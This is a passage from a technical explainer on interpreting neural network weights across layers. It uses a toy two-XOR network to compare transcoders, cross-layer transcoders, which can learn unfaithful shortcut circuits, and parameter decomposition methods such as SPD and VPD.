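The procedure correctly matches a with b and c with d. But it does not show that the network computes XOR, because that depends on the signs and biases. Someone who expected every pair to be an AND would find the right pairs but misinterpret them.

The paper's complete recoveries are all for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, it proposes writing each weight matrix as a product, W = CD. D would convert the sets of neurons in the previous layer into one number per feature, and C would distribute those numbers to the appropriate sets of neurons in the next layer. This would give the weights between hidden layers a meaning even if every neuron were polysemantic. The preliminary tests use a single hidden layer, with either an extra embedding layer before it or several outputs after it, so they do not show whether meaning can be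 carried from one hidden layer to another.

Researchers also use modular addition for this purpose. It means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number n, as on a clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) relates the structure that networks learn for this task to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to the theorem, if n is a product of numbers that share no factors, the remainders for those smaller numbers determine the remainder for n.

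For example, let n be 91, which is 7 × 13, and let the numbers be 60 and 50. Their sum is 110, which leaves a remainder of 19 after division by 91. The same answer follows from two smaller sums:

- Divided by 7, the numbers leave 4 and 1, which add up to 5. The possible answers are 5, 12, 19, 26 and so on.
- Divided by 13, they leave 8 and 11, which add up to 19, or 6 after removing another 13. The possible answers are 6, 19, 32 and so on.

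Only 19 is on both lists when we continue them up to 90. The paper calls its version of this idea the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

Naming features is difficult here even if each one has a single meaning. A feature for "remainder 5 after division by 7" would respond to 5, 12, 19 and 26, which look unrelated unless the reader is thinking about remainders. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* also cites work by Nanda and colleagues on small networks trained on modular arithmetic. They described the algorithm in these networks as a form of discrete Fourier transform, which represents numbers by waves. This may be compatible with a description in terms of remainders, since a wave that repeats every seven numbers has the same value at 5, 12 and 19. In either case, someone has to think of the right concept before the neurons make sense. It is harder to know which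 concepts to try when the network's task is to recognise dogs than when it is to do arithmetic.

### How errors in names build up

When we derive each name from the names below it, a mistake in the first layer carries over into later names. Suppose someone names neuron e "a is true", overlooking b, but names f, g and h correctly. Then e + f seems to mean "a or b", and i seems to mean "a or b, and c differs from d". The name for e is wrong on four of the sixteen inputs and the name for i on only two, but the name for i now has an OR of a and b where it should have an XOR.

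An illustrative calculation shows how quickly such mistakes could add up. Assume that:

- we read a neuron's weights correctly 95% of the time
- each neuron depends on three neurons in the layer below
- a single wrong name below makes the next name wrong
- mistakes are independent

If no two neurons share a neuron below them, the chance p_L that a name in hidden layer L is correct is

p_1 = 0.95 and p_L = 0.95 × (p_(L-1))³

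If each layer has only three relevant neurons, which all the neurons above share, there are fewer names to get wrong, so the chance of getting them all right falls more slowly.

| Hidden layer | No shared neurons | Three shared neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 81% | 81% |
| 3 | 51% | 70% |
| 4 | 13% | 60% |

These figures are not estimates for any real network. A neuron may depend on hundreds of others, which would make the problem worse, but many of those connections may have weights too small for a wrong name to matter. Mistakes may also be related, for example if someone misunderstands a whole family of neurons in the same way.

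We can stop the errors from building up by checking each name against the network's inputs before using it in the next layer. For neuron i, sixteen runs would expose the mistake about e. In a larger network, we could predict when a neuron should activate and test the prediction on new examples, including ones that activate it weakly. But a polysemantic neuron has no single name to test, so we need units that each have one meaning before we can work upwards.

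## Do sparser replacement layers reveal the steps between layers?

A common way to look for units with a single meaning is to train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations. The autoencoder has one wide hidden layer and learns to reproduce its input while keeping most of its hidden units at zero. Researchers treat each hidden unit as a feature, and many of these features respond to one recognisable thing.

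Suppose we train one sparse autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output. We can then name features on both sides of the layer, but we still don't know how the first set produces the second. The original MLP layer lies between them, and a typical feature combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, express the problem as a formula. If z is the activation of an earlier feature, y the output of the MLP layer and z' the activation of a later feature, the usual estimate of how much the earlier feature contributes to the later one is

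z × (∂z'/∂y) × (∂y/∂z)

The last factor is the rate at which the MLP's output changes with the earlier feature. This rate depends on which neurons are on, so the estimate holds only for one input. A test on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a certain later feature, but not whether English surnames also activate it or whether Polish surnames always do.

### Transcoders

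A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP layer itself. It receives the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output, using a hidden layer that is much wider than the original but mostly inactive:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each hidden unit is a feature. Its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, holds its incoming weights, and its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, holds its outgoing weights. Training minimises

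‖MLP(x) - TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term is the squared difference between the original output and the imitation. The second adds up the activations, so it discourages features from being active. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate imitation.

Now suppose that transcoders take the place of two MLP layers in a network with residual connections. Feature i in the earlier layer adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the shared list. Feature j in the later layer reads the list with its encoder vector. The direct contribution of i to j is therefore

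z_i × (dec_i · enc_j)

The part in brackets is the weight between the two features. It depends only on the transcoders, so we can calculate it once, and only z_i changes with the input. The whole expression is feature i's contribution to the total input to feature j. Whether j turns on also depends on its threshold and the other contributions.

For the two-XOR network, we can write ideal transcoders by hand because its neurons already have clear meanings. One first-layer feature copies neuron e and writes to place e of the shared list. The only second-layer feature copies neuron i and reads places e, f, g and h with a weight of 1 each. The weight between the two features is 1, the same as the original weight from e to i. If the neurons were polysemantic, the original weights would be hard to read, but we hope the feature weights would still be as easy to read as they are here.

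Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders on three language models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They counted the active features per token and measured how much worse the model predicted text when a transcoder replaced the MLP layer. At equal sparsity, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders in all three models. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 autoencoder features. They tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have disadvantaged the autoencoders.

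In a case study, researchers tried to work out what a feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small detects without looking at any text that activated it. A seventh-layer feature contributed to it. Two first-layer features had some of the strongest weights into that seventh-layer feature, one for pieces of Eastern European surnames such as "kowski" and "chenko" and one for English surnames such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". The researchers inferred that the seventh-layer feature detects surnames. Features for opening brackets, years and semicolons also contributed to the ninth-layer feature, so they guessed that it detects semicolons between citations in brackets. They then looked at the texts that activated it and found that the guess was right.

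They also revisited a known behaviour of GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They kept only the most important features or neurons of the eleventh MLP layer and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved more of the behaviour than neurons did. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, and even the complete transcoder did not fully match the original.

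Later results have not settled how transcoders compare with autoencoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) favours skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output, over both ordinary transcoders and autoencoders. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that published comparisons of sparsity and accuracy give different rankings. For tracing steps between layers, it matters more that transcoders provide feature weights that do not change with the input.

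Golimblevskaia and colleagues use these weights to describe features automatically, working from the early layers to the late ones. Their method, WeightLens, collects words that have unusually strong weights to a feature, either directly or through earlier features it has already described. It then runs each word through the model and discards those that do not activate the feature. For features that respond to particular words regardless of context, the descriptions were at least as good as those from existing methods. WeightLens uses only the strongest weights, because the meaningful ones are hard to distinguish from noise.

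### Weights that serve no function

Part of this noise comes from the limited size of the shared list. If the list has two places but must hold three unrelated features, their directions cannot all be perpendicular. The most even arrangement puts them 120° apart. A later feature that reads one of these directions with a weight of 1 then unavoidably has a weight of -1/2 from each of the other two, although these extra weights serve no purpose.

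In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such interference weights in a language model with a single transformer layer, 1,024 MLP neurons and a shared list of 256 numbers. They define interference weights as weights that connect interpretable units but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the MLP, then calculated every weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores. Together, these are the roughly 331 million weights of the rewritten model.

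In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN", even though the largest direct weight from "IN" to the output favours "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, this weight can only make predictions worse. The model still predicts "E" because its other parts lower the score of "utions" and all give "E" a fairly high score.

The researchers measured two properties of each weight. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction error, or loss, when they remove the weight. A negative value means that the weight does harm. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the predicted probabilities, in either direction:

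effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists the amounts that the weight adds to the tokens' scores, and Var_p is the variance of these amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability p. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the score of only one token. If the token's probability is 0.5, the effectiveness is ½ × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the probability is 0.001, the effectiveness is about 0.002, which is 250 times smaller because the token was already unlikely.

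The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The two most effective go to "T" and "E", in that order, and both are plausible after "IN".

Sorting by effectiveness does not remove all interference. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the range. The researchers also removed the least effective weights from the whole rewritten model and measured the loss on new text:

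| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

An increase of 0.01 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 1% on average. So most of the weights are nearly useless, but the 50 million that remain after the largest cut are still about 17 times the original model's 2.9 million parameters.

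A better measure might not help much. In another random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, but keeping 99% would take 13.6%. They suspect that the features are the problem and that a different set of units could have far fewer useful connections. Some of their transcoder's features are polysemantic.

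This model has only one MLP layer, so the study does not measure weights from one MLP layer to another. There is some evidence that deeper models have the same problem. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large commercial language model, the team had earlier found many weights between features that went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features each one connected were never active together.

Researchers can avoid interference by tracing only the features that are active on a chosen prompt, rather than looking for weights that apply to every input. They can also limit the connections during training. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* does this by letting each feature depend on only a few earlier ones. Because two features are then either connected or not, nobody has to choose a threshold afterwards. In early results, the features and connections often look interpretable, and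 the reconstruction becomes more accurate as more connections are allowed.

### Features that span several layers

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same feature often appears in several layers. *SCALAR* (2025) reports that 55–75% of the features active at a given layer came from earlier layers. The autoencoders in that study are designed to share earlier features with later layers, which may encourage this reuse.

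One possible reason for such repetition is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly compute one feature. With residual connections, we could spread neurons e, f, g and h of the two-XOR network over four successive layers, one neuron in each. Their only inputs, a, b, c and d, stay in the shared list, so their activations would not change. The four layers would act as one wide layer, and the sum e + f, which represents a XOR b, would be split across two of them. Neuron i has e, f, g and h as inputs, so it must come after them and computes a second step.

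Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders to represent such features only once. A feature still reads the shared list at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. If x_l is the input of the MLP in layer l and z_l is the list of feature activations there, then

z_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

predicted output of layer l = Σ_(k ≤ l) W_dec,k→l z_k

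JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. W_dec,k→l contains the decoder vectors that features in layer k use to write to layer l. If three successive layers each write a third of the same direction, one cross-layer feature can replace three ordinary ones.

All the layers train together. The loss adds up the squared prediction errors of every layer, plus a penalty for active features:

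λ Σ tanh(c × ‖dec_i‖ × z_i)

The sum covers all features in all layers, λ and c are constants, and ‖dec_i‖ is the length of the single vector formed by joining all the feature's decoder vectors end to end.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer language model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model at once. On prompts that the original model completed correctly but without great confidence, the version with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. This was a higher rate than with separate transcoders for each layer, but errors still built up from one layer to the next.

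To study a particular prompt, they add the remaining errors back as fixed corrections and keep the original attention patterns. The replacement then reproduces the original output exactly, and they can draw a graph of the contributions between active features. For example, given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word, and from those features to one that promotes "DAG".

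An exact match on one prompt is weak evidence for the steps in the graph, because the corrections guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement may use different mechanisms from the original model, so they changed features in the original model and checked whether the effects agreed with the graph. They generally did, with some deviations.

The spread of a feature's decoder vectors across layers is not good evidence that those layers compute it together. *fmxcoders* examines crosscoders, a related kind of network that looks for features shared across layers. The crosscoders' decoder weights were spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determined whether a feature was active.

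### A transcoder that memorises one input

Even a transcoder that replaces a single layer can match the layer's output without following the layer's steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number x in a list using two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x).

In the training data, each number is either zero or chosen at random between -1 and 1. With this data, the transcoder learns almost exactly the right features, one for the positive and one for the negative side of each number. Olah then makes one special input appear repeatedly. This input, p, has a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When p makes up 5% of the data, the transcoder learns a feature of the form

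p × ReLU(λ p · x - b)

which activates on p and writes p as the output. The original network treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network has not. The features for the first three numbers also change so that they no longer activate on p.

This happens because the correct method needs three active features for p, while the memorised one needs only one. Olah varied the repetition and the pressure for sparsity, and found that their product determined whether memorising features appeared.

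With λ = 1 and b = 2, the memorised feature has an activation of 3 - 2 = 1 for p and gives the correct output, (1, 1, 1) in the first three places. If the first input falls to 0.9, the correct output is (0.9, 1, 1). But the memorised feature's activation also falls to 0.9, so if the other features stay off, the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder therefore wrongly makes the second output depend on the first input.

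Olah therefore suggests comparing Jacobians, which are tables of the rates at which each output changes with each input. In the absolute-value network's Jacobian at p, only the entries that link an input to its own output are non-zero, while the memorised feature links all three inputs to all three outputs. Adding the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss removed the memorised feature, although the three ordinary features were still slightly inaccurate.

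Calculating the full difference for a large network would take too much computation, but random directions can be used to estimate it with much less. However, a transcoder could learn barely active features with large weights, which would change its Jacobian but have little other effect. Also, if the original layer holds features in superposition, some of its Jacobian is interference that we would not want to copy. Olah presents these ideas as preliminary.

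He also argues that separate transcoders for each layer can't depart too far from the model's own computation, because each one has to produce the right intermediate result after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every operation would probably have to be the same program. This constraint is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, which still has to reproduce every layer's output but may produce a late layer's output directly from features in an early one.

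### A cross-layer transcoder for the two-XOR network

In the two-XOR network, the cross-layer transcoder did take this shortcut. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, the transcoder rewrote a deep circuit as a sum of shallow ones.

Lange and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of both MLP layers for all 16 input combinations. They rescaled the recorded values so that errors in each layer would count equally, then trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer. With enough pressure for sparsity, the transcoder reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly, but its first-layer features produced both outputs and its second-layer features were never active.

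Only eight of the 32 first-layer features were ever active. Four correspond to the four inputs whose answer is true, and they write the intermediate results and the final answer together. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding results. On average, about two features were active per input.

The eight features work as a lookup table, like the alternative network with one hidden layer, which has one neuron for each input that makes the expression true. That network computes the right answer, but it isn't the one the researchers built. When the connection between the original network's two layers is cut, the network no longer computes the right answer, yet the transcoder suggests that both layers get their results directly from a, b, c and d.

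Separate transcoders for each layer did not make this mistake. They also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, and the second transcoder's encoder had non-zero weights only for places e, f, g and h. Its features activated only when the answer was true. Separate transcoders cannot skip the first step in the same way, because first-layer features cannot contribute to the second layer's output.

### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

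A cross-layer feature that is already active can write to more layers with little increase in its sparsity penalty. For example, if each decoder vector has a length of 1, joining the vectors for four layers gives a vector of length √4 = 2, not 4. The tanh function shrinks the difference further. With λ and c × z_i both set to 1, the penalty rises from about 0.76 for one layer to 0.96 for four.

| Arrangement | Penalty |
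|---|---|
| One feature writes to one layer | tanh(1) = 0.76 |
| One feature writes to four layers | tanh(2) = 0.96 |
| Four features each write to one layer | 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05 |

This discount is meant to let a feature that persists through several layers appear only once. But the training procedure cannot distinguish such a feature from one that skips a real intermediate step. If both XORs are true, the original steps require three active features, such as e, g and i, while a single lookup feature can write all three results.

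The advantage is less clear for the other inputs. The original steps need one active feature if only one XOR is true, and none if neither is. Over all 16 inputs, copies of the five original neurons would average 1.25 active features, fewer than the two that the cross-layer transcoder used. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers rescaled the activations and a neuron that is off may no longer have a value of zero. Still, the toy network is better evidence that training can arrive at a shortcut than that the shortcut always needs fewer active features.

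Like the network with one hidden layer, a lookup table for ten pairs of inputs would need 1,024 features just for the cases where the answer is true. The penalty does not discourage this, because it counts only active features, and just one of the 1,024 would be active at a time. The total number of available features does limit the table's size. Lange and colleagues accept that in realistic networks the table may become too large, which would force a transcoder to represent the intermediate steps.

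### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Nobody knows the true steps of a large language model, so the evidence from these models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer, of which about 12 to 15 were active on average. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Separate transcoders, which they also trained jointly, had similar numbers in every layer. One would expect this difference if early features in the cross-layer version did some of what later features would otherwise do.

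They then compared existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B by calculating how much the features in each layer contributed to the model's top prediction for each prompt. The contributions accumulated steadily from layer to layer with separate transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder. They report using 60 prompts in their description but 45 in the caption of the results. The two sets of transcoders also came from different groups, so the contrast may have other causes.

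One prompt came from the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The separate transcoders contain late features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote such verbs. These features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers reversed the features' effect, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". A similar change occurred with a made-up licence.

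They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph. There, the prediction seems to come from a memorised sequence, while the separate transcoders suggest that general knowledge of grammar also plays a part. The steering experiment supports a role for grammar, since features that existed only in the transcoder would be unlikely to have such a specific effect. But the researchers admit that the separate transcoders could be wrong about this prompt.

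A larger study shows that the pattern in GPT-2 small is not universal. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. Their method activates exactly 360 features per token and learns during training how to divide them among the layers.

| Layer | Average number of active features |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13.8 |
| 16 | 14.4 |
| 36 | 0.9 |

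The third layer gets more features than the difficulty of reconstructing its output would suggest, and the last layer gets very few. Zhuo and colleagues relate both observations to how easily early layers can write to later ones. But the number of features peaks in the middle of the network, where the MLP outputs are hardest to reconstruct. A JumpReLU transcoder trained on the same model peaked in the same layer, so the new selection method does not explain the peak. Early features in Qwen3-8B may do some of the later layers' work without fully replacing the middle layers' features.

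### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

One reader of the two-XOR experiment objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested testing the transcoder on inputs other than +1 and -1.

The alternative network with one hidden layer, which the lookup table resembles, agrees with the original network on all sixteen normal inputs but would fail such a test. For the input (1.5, -1.5, 0, 0), neuron e of the original network is ReLU(3 - 1) = 2 and the other first-layer neurons are 0, so i = ReLU(2 - 1) = 1. In the alternative network, the two neurons with the highest totals both compute ReLU(3 - 3) = 0, so the answer is 0 and the two networks disagree.

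Lange agreed that such a test would be useful, but replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement. Two programs could always multiply numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so comparing their outputs would not show how they differ. That difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict what a network will do, but it matters for finding out how one hidden layer uses the results of another, because the description must then include the intermediate results.

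Lange and colleagues proposed several remedies but had not systematically tested them. They considered it most promising to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, instead of joining the vectors and measuring the length of the result. A feature that writes to four layers would then count as 4 instead of 2. But if the tanh still applies to the total, the penalty in the earlier example rises only from 0.96 to 1.00, far below the 3.05 for four separate features. This may be why another researcher, who tried the change on Qwen 3, saw little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers.

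Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, for example five. This would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training. It would not have helped with the two-XOR network, where the shortcut spans only two neighbouring layers. A third option is to reward features that match the activations of real neurons. This would address the problem more directly, but it would work less well where the neurons are polysemantic, and polysemanticity is the reason for using transcoders.

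## Can the weights be split into parts that work across layers?

A transcoder is a new layer trained to imitate an existing one, so it can produce the same outputs through different steps. Parameter decomposition instead writes the network's own weights as a sum of parts, with the goal that each input needs only a few of them.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across several neurons and layers, but they could still form one part of the sum. Removing that part should change the output when the network uses the fact, but not otherwise.

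### Removing weights from the two-XOR network

We can write the first weight matrix of the two-XOR network as a sum of four matrices, each of which keeps the row for one neuron and has zeros everywhere else. To ablate one of these parts, fully or partly, we multiply it by a number m between 0 and 1 and leave the biases as they are. For the input (1, -1, 1, -1), this has the following effects:

| Weights multiplied by m | Activation of that neuron | Answer i |
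|---|---|---|
| into e | ReLU(2m - 1) | ReLU(2m - 1) |
| into f | 0 | 1 |
| into g | ReLU(2m - 1) | ReLU(2m - 1) |
| into h | 0 | 1 |

We can remove the weights into f and h, separately or together, fully or in part, without changing the answer, but the weights into e and g affect it. Reducing the weights into e by 10% lowers the answer from 1 to 0.8, and halving them lowers it to 0.

For the twelve inputs whose answer is false, we can remove any combination of weights without changing the answer, because the bias of -1 keeps neuron i off. So we can use this test to find which weights produce a true answer, but not to explain why an answer is false.

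### Three versions of the method

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from January 2025, treats all the weights of a network as one long list θ and looks for components P_1, P_2 and so on, each as long as θ. For every input, it estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps the k components with the largest estimates and sets the others to zero. Training minimises three losses:

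- Faithfulness is the average squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. It makes the components add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality is the difference between the network's output and the output with only the k chosen components. It makes a few components sufficient.
- Simplicity is the sum of λ^p over the singular values λ of the chosen components' matrices, with p between 0 and 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of several independent directions, so this loss favours components that use few directions and few layers.

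An APD component can span several layers from the start, but it takes up as much memory as the whole network. The results also depend heavily on k, and nobody knows in advance how many components a real network uses per input. APD uses the rate at which the output changes to estimate the effect of removing a component, and this estimate can be misleading.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems with a second version, SPD. It splits each weight matrix W separately into subcomponents:

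W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

V_c is a list of incoming weights and U_c is a list of outgoing weights. The entry in row r and column s of U_c V_cᵀ is the r-th number in U_c times the s-th number in V_c. Every row is a multiple of V_c, so the matrix has rank one. A subcomponent uses V_c to compute a single weighted sum of the activations it receives, then outputs U_c multiplied by that sum. The weights into neuron e already have this form, since V = (1, -1, 0, 0) computes a - b and U = (1, 0, 0, 0) sends the result to e.

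SPD doesn't need k. It trains small auxiliary networks to predict the causal importance g_c of each subcomponent on each input, as a number between 0 and 1. (The subscript distinguishes it from neuron g.) A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay intact, and 0 means that we should be able to remove as much of it as we like. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c) r_c

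where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1, so the mask always lies between g_c and 1. For (1, -1, 1, -1), the correct importances are 1 for the weights into e and g, and 0 for those into f and h. The masks for f and h might be 0.2 and 0.7 at one training step and 0.9 and 0.1 at the next, and the answer has to stay the same.

SPD has four losses:

- Faithfulness is again the average squared difference between the weights and the sum of the parts.
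- Stochastic reconstruction is the change in the network's output under random masks.
- Layerwise reconstruction is the same change with masks in only one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal.
- Importance minimality is the sum of g_c^p over all subcomponents, with p above 0. Without it, SPD could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 and never remove anything.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, May 2026) introduced the third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Random masks are unlikely to include the most damaging combination, so VPD searches for it by repeatedly adjusting the masks in the direction that increases the error, while keeping each between g_c and 1. It also predicts importance with a single, larger network that receives activations from all layers.

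| Loss in VPD | What it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in output under random masks | Unimportant subcomponents are removable in typical combinations |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in output under the worst masks found | They are removable in damaging combinations too |
| Importance minimality | Sum of g_c^p | Each input needs few subcomponents |
| Frequency minimality | How often each subcomponent matters, with extra weight on frequent ones | Separate mechanisms do not share a subcomponent |
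| Remainder | Size of the difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents | The subcomponents account for nearly all the weights |

VPD adds the remainder back as an extra part, so the sum always equals the original weights exactly.

### Why every combination matters

Removing all the unimportant parts at once and checking the output would be too weak a test. For example, suppose we add two invented parts to the second matrix of the two-XOR network, one that raises the weight from e to i by 3 and another that lowers it by 3. They cancel, so the parts still add up to the true weights.

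For (1, -1, 1, -1), removing both parts leaves the answer at 1, so both would count as unimportant under the weaker test. But if we remove only the part that raises the weight, the weight from e becomes -2, the total is -2 + 1 - 1 = -2, and the answer falls to 0. Both parts therefore count as important under the stricter test. Because importance is penalized, training tends to eliminate them.

In a large network, even a lookup table would pass the weaker test. Braun and colleagues describe a decomposition with one invented part for each training example, where each part by itself produces the right output for its example. We could build these parts without looking inside the network. They fail the stricter test because parts made for other examples would be partly switched on and disturb the output.

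The stricter test also lets us combine explanations. Suppose one set of parts explains the output for one input and a second set explains it for another. If the output stays right whether each unimportant part is present or absent, both sets together should give the right output for both inputs. We could then build up from single inputs to a description of the whole network.

### Which split do the losses prefer?

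Even the stricter test leaves a choice. There are at least three ways to write the first matrix of the two-XOR network as a sum of rank-one parts:

- One part per pair: one part computes a - b and sends it to e, and to f with the opposite sign. The other does the same for c, d, g and h.
- One part per neuron, as above.
- One part per true answer: for (1, -1, 1, -1), V = (0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5) and U = (1, 0, 1, 0), so the part looks at the entire input and turns on e and g together. The other three inputs with a true answer have similar parts.

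In all three cases the parts add up exactly to the matrix, and we can remove the unimportant ones in any combination without changing the answer.

| Split | Parts | Parts needed for a true answer | Inputs that need each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per pair | 2 | 2 | 4 of 16 |
| Per neuron | 4 | 2 | 2 of 16 |
| Per true answer | 4 | 1 | 1 of 16 |

Importance minimality doesn't distinguish between the first two splits, since both use two parts for a true answer. The frequency minimality loss is lower with one part per neuron, because no input needs both e and f. Braun and colleagues introduced this loss for cases like this, where mechanisms that work on different inputs add up to a matrix of rank one. In this example, however, the split with the higher loss is the one that groups the neurons by XOR.

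Both losses are lowest for the last split, although it resembles the lookup table that the cross-layer transcoder learned. It is less misleading than that table, because its parts write only to e, f, g and h, and the network still needs the second matrix to compute i. It works only because there are two pairs. With ten pairs, the corresponding 1,024 parts would add up to 51.2 times the true weights, so the faithfulness requirement would rule them out. These comparisons were calculated by hand, and training might settle on a different split.

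### Functions spread over several layers

To test whether the method can find parts that span layers, the researchers trained small networks with residual connections. Each network receives 100 or 102 numbers between -1 and 1, most of them zero, and must return x + ReLU(x) for each number x. A fixed random matrix spreads the inputs across a shared vector of 1,000 numbers. The residual connections carry x to the output, so the MLP layers only need to compute ReLU(x).

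Each network has half as many neurons as inputs, so it can't give every function its own neuron. After training, the functions share neurons, and in the deeper networks each function uses neurons in several layers. The researchers expected the incoming weights to split into one part per function, with each part spanning all the MLP layers.

| MLP layers | Neurons | Inputs | Result with APD | Result with SPD |
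|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | One component per function, though some partly covered a second | 100 subcomponents, one per function |
| 2 | 25 + 25 | 100 | Components spanned both layers, but more of them covered two functions | 100 components spanning both layers |
| 3 | 17 + 17 + 17 | 102 | Difficult to decompose because of sensitivity to settings | 102 components spanning all three layers |

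Braun and colleagues checked APD's one-layer result by removing half of the components at random. The output usually changed little if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they removed them.

In the two-layer network, SPD's components made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, and the researchers did not know why. The results for the two- and three-layer networks also varied with the random starting point of training.

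The two methods gave different results for the outgoing weights. In the one-layer network, APD found roughly one component per function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all needed for nearly every input, which makes them equivalent to a single component containing the whole matrix. In the deeper networks, SPD found a similar component spread over the outgoing weights of all the layers. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right and that APD's result came from a poor choice of k. The correct decomposition of these networks therefore had to be partly inferred, whereas we know every step of the computation in the two-XOR network.

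These networks also have a simpler structure than the two-XOR network, because ReLU(x) takes only one nonlinear step, whereas neuron i needs the results of an earlier step. The toy networks therefore show that SPD can collect a function spread across several layers, but not that it can separate successive steps.

### Does SPD find only a basis or the whole matrix?

A reader of the SPD paper objected that the method can discover little because it works on one weight matrix at a time, and a matrix on its own is linear. The reader argued that SPD can therefore only find an exact basis, meaning a set of independent directions, or return the whole matrix. The toy networks seemed to confirm this. Their 100 inputs occupy 100 independent directions in the list of 1,000 places, and SPD found those directions in the incoming weights. In the outgoing weights, where many functions share 50 neurons, it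 returned the whole matrix.

One of the researchers replied that SPD evaluates a part by its effect on the output of the whole network, including its nonlinear functions. If neurons after a matrix switch on and off, SPD will usually split the matrix into many parts. For example, the first matrix of the two-XOR network has only two independent directions as a linear map, a - b and c - d. But because of the ReLU functions, we can remove the weights into e, f, g and h separately, depending on the input.

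The researcher also defended the result for the outgoing weights, arguing that reading each function's result separately from shared neurons would add a lot of noise, so a trained network would probably use one linear map for all the functions. If so, a separate part for each function would describe something the network doesn't do. An experiment in the SPD paper supports this view. The researchers took a network that stores five features in two dimensions and inserted a matrix that leaves its input unchanged. SPD split this matrix into two parts, not five, which the researchers count as a success.

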